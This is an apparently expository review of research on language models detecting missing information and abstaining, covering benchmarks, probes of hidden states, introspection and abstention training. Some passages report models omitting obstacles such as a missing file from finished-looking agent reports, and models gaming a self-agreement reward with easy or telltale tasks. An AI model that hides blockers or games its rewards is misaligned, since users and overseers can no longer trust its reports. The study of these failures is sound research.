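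The repetition is there because a single attempt is unreliable. One passage reported that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. Asked how much the band earned from the tour, the model once objected that the passage did not separate tour income from other income, and another time accepted the figure. (The objection seems quite reasonable, although the test's official label is "sufficient".)

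The method beat two simpler ones on nine of eleven collections of questions. On questions about BBC news articles, it judged 78.8% of the passages correctly, compared with 66.9% for the better of the simpler methods. But on SQuAD 2.0, a standard test with short factual questions, it was right only 69.5% of the time, while asking GPT-4o whether the passage was sufficient gave 82.9%. On another collection, the method scored 57.6% and GPT-4o scored 78.1%. The checking step accepts reasonable inferences from the passage, which may be too lenient for tests that require a literal answer. The comparison also depends on how each collection distinguishes an inference from missing information.

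### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge and updates the results as new models appear. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

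In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a lowest guess rate of 4% on the revised set, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At the high end, its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55% of the questions it could not answer correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra on 59%.

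A model can know more than others and still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67. Correct answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it and abstentions do not affect it. If the score is simply the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

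A low guess rate is not enough by itself either. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A program could get a rate that low by abstaining on everything. But a program that knew half the answers and abstained at random could reach a rate of 4% only by abstaining on about 92% of questions, including most of those it could answer. A low rate together with many correct answers is therefore good evidence that a model can tell which facts it lacks.

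The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. Those results come from the older questions, so they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, guesses more than its predecessor.

### Obstacles in the middle of a task

Models also work as agents, carrying out tasks with files and software, and may find only halfway through a task that something is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two of the company's alignment tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

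Such an omission can do more harm than a wrong answer to a quiz question. Someone who receives a finished-looking report cannot tell that the agent wrote it without one of the files, just as nobody could tell from England's Covid-19 figures that cases were missing. The success of the added instructions suggests that the models had often detected the obstacle without reporting it. But the instructions might instead have made them check more carefully, and the final reports alone do not show which happened.

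### Graders, clues and instructions

These rates depend on a person or program deciding which responses count as abstaining. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of responses. An error of that size makes small differences between models unreliable, but it could hardly explain results that range from almost zero to almost 100%.

Hedged answers are the hardest to grade. Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 answer parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the only question was whether a model had answered or withheld, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30. After Mohammadi added a category for correct answers with an unsupported claim attached, they agreed on 18, and on 20 once the rules were clearer. Some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. Changing the judge also changed the ranking. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Haiku itself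 handled 54% of the parts correctly without the added instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same responses, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%.

An answer can also count as an abstention and still contain made-up details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false information in 11 of them. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision with a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

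A model might also recognise the style of a trick question without detecting that information is missing. The test by Ren and colleagues has this weakness because its defective and sound questions come from different collections. One question is about what deaf people hear when they think and another is about an edit to a Wikipedia page, so a program could tell many of the defective questions from the sound ones by topic. The paired problems in AbstentionBench are better, though a problem without its background is noticeably short. Jung and Gonen had two people rate their concepts. The raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but the invented events and works less specific.

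Models may also have seen published test questions in training. Artificial Analysis checked whether this affected scores by comparing results on its public and private questions, and found an average difference of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The other tests have no such check, and SelfAware has been public since 2023.

Instructions also change the results, as the pilot study and OpenAI's experience with Codex show. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more false abstentions, but they doubted that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. A published rate therefore describes a model under particular test conditions. A rate measured without any instruction about abstaining describes the model's default behavior, which matters to users but is not the limit of what the model can detect.

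### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

The results on invented terms show how hard it is to tell whether a model missed a gap in its information or detected it and answered anyway. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6.3% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but described 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. So for at least a third of the terms, it could detect a problem but still supplied a meaning. It may have detected the problem both times and ignored it when asked for a meaning, or only the question about existence may have triggered a check.

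Abstentions are ambiguous too. A model may be right to decline a question but do so for the wrong reason, like those that called the question about the joke vague. It may also decline because training has made it cautious about anything that looks unusual. A written chain of reasoning gives some further evidence, but it is also output and may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers therefore also examine models' internal activity.

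## Measurements inside language models

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. The lists are the model's *hidden states*. Anyone who can run a model on their own machines can record and change its hidden states.

### Reading activity and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads hidden states. A researcher could build one for missing information like this:

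1. Give the model 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, and record the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model answers.
2. Choose a weight for every number in the hidden state, so that the weighted total tends to be high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the total for new questions.

Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and still answer many questions it should decline.

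If a probe works on new questions, the hidden states contain information about which questions are answerable, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*. They change the hidden states, for example by adding the pattern that usually accompanies unfamiliar names, and check whether the answer changes. They also try random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance might alter an answer.

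### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then broke the model's hidden states down into *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. They looked for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

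The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another for "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Interventions showed that these features affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they changed the model's weights so that nothing could activate the feature, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in larger models.

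The features had much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, the model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening either feature changed this tendency only slightly.

### Declining by default

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude declines to answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, any question from a user activates features that lead the model to say it cannot answer, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name leaves the default on, and the model says it has no record of him. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question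 about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

A half-familiar name can produce the same kind of error without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, which helped to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, although it could not name one of his papers. The model declined when the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, and also when they asked about a less well-known researcher.

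The question was about a paper, but the model had in effect checked whether it had information about the person. SCHOLAR relied on a similar assumption about Uruguay's oil. A program that works this way can easily fail to detect that it lacks a fact about a familiar subject.

This account of Claude is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not stop the model from saying which sport Michael Jordan plays.

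Some errors may leave no sign that the model lacks information. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes invented answers with no basis in what a model has learned from those that follow a misleading association, such as the link between Karpathy and famous papers in his field. Inside the model, the second kind resembles the recall of a true fact. The hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether the answer is true.

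### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly models lean towards answering just before they write anything. They used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and took 1,000 questions from each of three collections:

- **KUQ**, which includes open questions that have no definite answer
- **SQuAD 2.0**, which pairs questions with short passages, some of which do not contain the answer
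- **MuSiQue**, whose questions require several documents, one of which may be missing

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Some tokens begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence", and Nguyen and colleagues counted all the others as beginning an answer. They defined

margin = (highest score of an answering token) − (highest score of an abstaining token)

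A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81 (range 0.64 to 0.91). But the margin still fell on the answering side for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find out which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues examined its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. Each of these components adds its output to the hidden states, so the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. The search went as follows:

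1. Give every component a dial that scales its output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
2. Adjust all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. Continue from these settings in two separate runs, one with extra pressure on every dial towards 1 and one with pressure towards 0.

If a component does not matter, its dial moves in whichever direction it is pushed. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its dial stays high when pushed towards 0, and abstention-promoting if its dial stays low when pushed towards 1. A median of 5.2% of components fell into one of these groups.

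The components that promote commitment to an answer tend to be in earlier layers. Even on questions that the model will correctly decline, the lean towards answering grows over the first 80% of the model's depth, then drops sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model will answer, the lean keeps growing until about 90% of the depth, then drops too little to reverse the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group by up to three times:

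| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the components that promote committing to an answer by a factor of ten almost eliminated wrongly declined questions. Some unanswerable questions still got answers even when the components that promote abstention were amplified a thousandfold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have signals to abstain, but these act late and are often too weak.

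The table suggests that weakness is only part of the problem. The unmodified models declined answerable questions at about the same rate as they answered unanswerable ones, and strengthening abstention mostly replaced the second error with the first. The names of the groups are also a little misleading. The search keeps a dial up if the component pushes towards answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the commitment-promoting components are the ones that distinguish the two kinds. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, and the mean AUROC fell by 0.17.

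It is also unclear how many of the wrongly answered questions produced a signal to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure as one of control rather than knowledge, but an AUROC of 0.81 across all questions doesn't show that a model detected the gap in any particular one. They trained a small classifier on the components' separate contributions, which raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. Most of the gain came from answerable questions, where wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that failures to abstain on unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Many of the questions still missed may have produced little signal to abstain.

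### New subjects and longer conversations

A probe that detects missing quantities in mathematics problems might be responding to a general sign of missing information or to something specific to those problems. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one collection of questions and applied them unchanged to others. They used six models, except for conversations, where they used four.

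| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with missing information | Another collection of the same kind | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages without the answer | Another collection of the same kind | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Mathematics problems | 0.46–0.57 |
| Single questions | Conversations (middle and late layers, three of four models) | 0.20–0.55 |

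The probes therefore carried over when the same kind of information was missing. It remains unclear whether models have a separate representation for questions that nobody can answer. The collections of such questions, including SelfAware, took their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so the two kinds differ in vocabulary. A classifier based only on which words a question contained reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware. The same classifier failed on one of the mathematics collections, where the two versions of each problem are almost identical, so the probe must have used more than vocabulary there.

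In the conversations, a user revealed a task's requirements one message at a time. Kamiński and colleagues labelled 1,661 points in 423 conversations by whether the model had enough information yet. Probes trained on single questions usually indicated that the model had enough information one or two messages before it did. New probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but so did a simple measure of how much of the conversation had passed. When the researchers compared only points at the same message number, the probes did about as well as a classifier given only the words of the user's messages.

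Kamiński and colleagues then had the models ask a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that information was missing. Information was missing 74–88% of those times, compared with 54–58% when the researchers chose the moments at random. Yet the models completed more tasks than usual in only two of four cases, and fewer in one. Even perfect detection would have raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points over the rate achieved with the probe, because the models often failed to make good use of the user's clarification.

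### Reports about internal states

When a model says it does not know something, it might be drawing on its internal state or repeating what people or other models typically say. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions. A report must be accurate, and it must change if the state it describes changes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the fact about its state before or while reporting it.

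In *concept injection*, researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. In some trials, it names the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a version in which researchers inject the concept during the first part of a conversation and stop before asking about it. The input text is the same with or without the injection, but under some prompts the model's responses still carry information about which concept was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

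Other experiments did not find this ability. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable. The model could be trained to name the state, but without that training it reported it hardly more often than in control conditions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

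Experiments with injected concepts give only indirect evidence about missing information, because the model has to read something that is present. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to ignorance by giving six models definitions and asking for the word that matched each one. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15–29% of the English definitions.

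When the models failed to give the right word, they often still had it in some form. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism", but after Xia and colleagues told it that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across the English failures, the models succeeded 62% of the time when given the correct first letter, compared with 11% when they simply tried again.

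Before the models tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognising it among four options. These ratings predicted failure no better than chance. Signals computed from the model, including a probe and the amount of variation among its answers, did better, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84. Xia and colleagues advise that when a wrong word would have serious consequences, people should use measurements of the model instead of asking it how confident it is.

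### Whether a readable signal is knowledge

A probe may succeed by relying mostly on information about the question rather than the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested this with a separate text model of 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on the small model's representation of each question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 without access to Llama's hidden states. Some subjects and types of question are harder than others, and a classifier can learn which ones from a record of Llama's errors.

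On a collection called ParaRel, a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89, just 0.06 more than the classifier given only the question. When the test questions covered subjects absent from the training questions, both scores fell, but the difference grew to 0.13. Some of the probe's information therefore seems to concern the model, though much less than one might infer from its original score.

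Several other comparisons gave similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points compared with features of the prompt. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals taken from the output raised the AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06. Xia and colleagues predicted a model's failures better from how often five other models failed on the same word than from any of their probes.

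Measuring whether a model will decline to answer is different from measuring whether its answer is true. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the hidden states must in some way encode whether the model will decline, because they produce that decision, but the model need not represent whether its answer matches the world. The same limit applies to a reasoning program and its store.

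The main reply to the view that probes only detect surface features comes from intervention experiments. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, and the researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen answer. They then gave it the same questions with an option to abstain. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did.

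Kumaran and colleagues then changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. Adding a pattern for low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and adding the opposite pattern reduced this to 7.0%. The patterns therefore affect the decision to abstain, but they may not reflect confidence alone. The researchers built them by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak, so adding the high-confidence pattern may partly have pushed the model directly towards answering.

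Many researchers would count information as self-knowledge only if the program uses it. McCarthy's test, applied to missing information, requires this and also requires the state to depend on the item being missing. The unknown-name features in Gemma meet the first requirement, because they affect whether the model declines to answer. But they depend on whether a name is familiar, which is an imperfect sign that the model has the fact. The signal that Kamiński and colleagues found in conversations may depend on missing information, but they did not test whether the models use it. An abstention signal can still qualify when other components outweigh it, as the state of McCarthy's thermostat does when its wires are cut.

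To show that a model's internal state depends on what information the model lacks, and not on how a question is worded, researchers need to keep the question the same. They could ask it of two copies of a model, only one of which had learned the answer. If a signal consistently differed between the copies, and altering it changed their answers, it would be hard to attribute the signal to the question.

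## Experiments that train models to admit missing information

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so a model that guesses when it has any chance of being right will score higher on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between model versions and training methods, so the scores can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the tests.

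On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

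p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

1. Answering pays if this is greater than zero.
2. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns the condition into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0.
3. The two terms in pt cancel, which leaves p > t.

The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
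|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |

Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same choices. The right value of t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In Kalai and colleagues' example, making up the meaning of an acronym matters less than making up the capacity limit of a lift.

### Stating the penalty in the question

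A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open-rubric* evaluations, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. The model can then guess if mistakes aren't penalized and avoid guessing if the penalty is large, as students do in an exam.

To see how this would affect developers' choices, they tried a simple method for reducing made-up answers. A model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without this check and with it:

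| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's score because it also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every score. The middle column supports the check less than it appears to, because with no penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

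GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%, when the question stated that only correct answers earned credit. It then declined almost no questions. About 9% of its additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had given before, so it had evidently chosen fairly well which questions to decline.

The experiment did not train any of these models, and stating a penalty did not enable them to judge their chances of answering correctly with any accuracy. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Users also rarely state a penalty.

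Researchers have started to use stated stakes in training too. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), each training question comes with a sentence about risk that conveys how much credit abstaining earns. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) put the threshold t in each prompt and trained the model Qwen3-14B by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model responds to each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. They compared four versions of this training, one of which always scored the model as if t were 0.75, whatever the prompt stated. None of the changes they tested brought a consistent gain. The training used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better.

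### The detection-to-abstention gap

A model may notice that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The *detection-to-abstention gap* is the difference between how often a model notices missing information and how often it then abstains.

Gu and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each response, including its written reasoning, recognised that necessary information was missing. A separate prompt asked whether the response abstained. Five people labelled 300 responses for each of the two tasks, and the judge agreed with them on about 96%. "Noticing" a gap here means writing something about it, because the judge can't detect a sign that exists only in the model's hidden states.

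The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-30B Thinking and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 Distill. Before any further training, Qwen noticed missing information in 52.9% of the cases where something was missing but abstained in only 21.1%. Gu and colleagues then trained both models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of intact problems, mostly mathematical, and problems with a premise removed. They used this reward:

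| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing information | none exists | 0 | 1 |

After this training, Qwen noticed missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%. (The paper's main results table gives 69.4% for noticing, which would make the remaining gap about 6 percentage points instead of 14.)

Gu and colleagues' reward trains a model to recognise a defective question, but it discourages the model from abstaining when the question is sound and the model can't answer it. On a sound question, a wrong guess scores 0 and abstaining scores −1, so a model that is confident the question is sound should guess. Kalai and colleagues' penalty favours abstaining in that case.

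### Judge-Then-Solve

To close the gap, Gu and colleagues made the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. They call this method *Judge-Then-Solve*. In one of their examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The task is to find how many slices are left. The model works through these steps:

1. It lists what the question provides and what it asks for.
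2. It checks whether anything necessary is missing. Here it is the total number of slices.
3. It writes a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable".
4. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it stops reasoning and tells the user what is missing. Otherwise it goes on to solve the problem.

The models first learned this format from 1,091 examples that GPT-5.2 had written. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward made up of four parts:

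- **Format.** The model earns 1 point for following the steps.
- **Consistency.** It earns 1 point if its final response fits its verdict.
- **Task.** It earns the reward in the table above, but only if it has earned both of the other points.
- **Length.** After a failure, it gains or loses up to 0.1 points. Shorter reasoning scores better if the model answered a question with missing information, and longer reasoning scores better if it failed on a sound one.

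Gu and colleagues also tried an instruction without any training. It asked the model to check first whether all the necessary information was available. The results, in percent, were:

| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained when information was missing | Declined a sound question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, instruction only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 1.2 |
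| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4 or 77.8 | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek, instruction only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 7.6 |

With Judge-Then-Solve, models that noticed missing information abstained more than 99% of the time. This is partly because the format requires a model to stop once it writes "unanswerable". The overall abstention rates are better evidence, and they rose a lot. But Qwen still failed to notice the gap in 27% of cases, the same as with the instruction alone. So compared with the instruction, training mainly taught Qwen to act on what it noticed, while DeepSeek also learned to notice much more.

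Training may have reduced performance on sound questions by more than the table shows. Gu and colleagues report that correctness fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. These figures appear to count only the questions the model answered, since one intermediate version of Qwen answered only 76.8% of the sound questions but has a correctness of 89.0%. If so, the share of all sound questions answered correctly fell from about 92% to 80% for DeepSeek and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen.

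That intermediate version, which had learned the format but not yet gone through reinforcement learning, declined 23% of the sound questions. Reinforcement learning, which penalises false abstention, reduced this to about 5%. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Rewarding an early stop

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared reasoning models with people. They gave each volunteer six questions from a set of 24, half of which were unanswerable. The 83 volunteers whose data they kept spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of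 their reasoning. Much of the rest consisted of repeated attempts at a solution, often with an invented number in place of the missing one.

The researchers designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises whatever a model writes after it first mentions that something is missing. If the reasoning has n sentences and the first mention is in sentence k, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

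Abstaining counts as correct when information is missing. Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10. It gets 0.625 if it abstains after 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it abstains after 12. If it writes 40 sentences and then answers anyway, it gets 0.125. A model that never mentions the gap and answers wrongly gets 0.5, because the last term is then zero. The reward is therefore lower for a model that mentions a gap and then guesses than for one that guesses without mentioning it.

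A model could also exploit the formula by mentioning the missing information later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier, and the reasoning became shorter overall.

The researchers trained four small models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One was based only on whether the response was right, and the other also subtracted a penalty for length. The first two columns of figures are averages over all four models. The last two cover only the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench.

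| Reward | Length of reasoning on unanswerable questions (tokens) | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on false premises and matters of opinion | Abstention on other unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | – | 46% | 69% |
| Right response only | 1,170 | −2 points | 73% | 85% |
| Right response, minus length | 243 | −9 points | 73% | 84% |
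| SURE | 591 | −3 points | 61% | 77% |

Tsvilodub and colleagues report that SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average. On AbstentionBench, however, simply rewarding correct responses improved abstention more than SURE did. SURE also cut the reasoning by nearly half while preserving most of the models' accuracy on answerable questions, and a plain penalty for length did not do both. These results show that a model can abstain more often while reasoning less, but not that shorter reasoning makes models abstain.

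### Rewarding agreement with oneself

All these methods need somebody to label which training questions lack information. An earlier approach used graded answers instead. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues argued that prompting alone doesn't produce reliable confidence estimates, and found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to train a model to give better ones.

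Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to do without labels during training. Their method starts from 100 verified examples and repeats this cycle up to 30 times:

1. The model proposes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It judges each task eight times, independently.
3. The reward is the share of the eight verdicts that agree with the majority.
4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

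The reward depends on how often the model's verdicts agree, not on whether they are right. A model that wrongly calls a task feasible all eight times gets a reward of 1, while a model that is right six times and wrong twice gets 0.75. In spot checks, Kale and Dhami found that the models had begun to propose tasks that were too simple or too complex, because certain phrases made agreement more likely. They added filters to remove repetitive tasks, telltale keywords and unnatural wording.

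They first tested whether a model judged a task the same way it had when proposing it. The match rate rose from 33.6% to 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The paper describes Llama's improvement as 28%, which is relative to its starting rate.) This test measures almost the same thing as the reward, so some improvement was to be expected.

The SelfAware collection is a more independent test. After training, the F1 score on it rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. Kale and Dhami used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, so if the score is for recognising unanswerable ones, a program that never answered would again get 66.7. Llama was still below that score, and Qwen was barely above it.

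It is also unclear whether the models were judging what they lacked. Late in training, one task Qwen classed as infeasible was to find the best way to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model would normally decline such a request because it is harmful, even if no information is missing.

### Habit or ability

A model could make many of these gains by learning to refuse certain kinds of questions, such as word problems that lack a number. If it had instead learned to assess its own information, it should also detect kinds of missing information that its training did not include, and it should not start refusing questions it can answer.

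The evidence on false abstention is fairly encouraging. Judge-Then-Solve raised DeepSeek's abstention on questions with missing information by 70 percentage points and its false abstention by 8. A general reluctance to answer would have raised both by similar amounts, which is roughly what happened when the commit–abstain study amplified the components that promote abstention. SURE did less well. In a test on 1,000 questions, a version of Qwen3 trained with it still declined 18% of the answerable ones, though a method that used a probe to stop the reasoning declined 33%. Kale and Dhami do not report false abstention separately.

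There is less evidence that models trained to abstain will also do so when a new kind of information is missing. Gu and colleagues trained on mostly mathematical problems and tested on mathematics, history, science and medical cases, but their main results combine all of these subjects. The missing item in the added subjects is also part of the background to a question, so the kind of gap is much the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same two collections.

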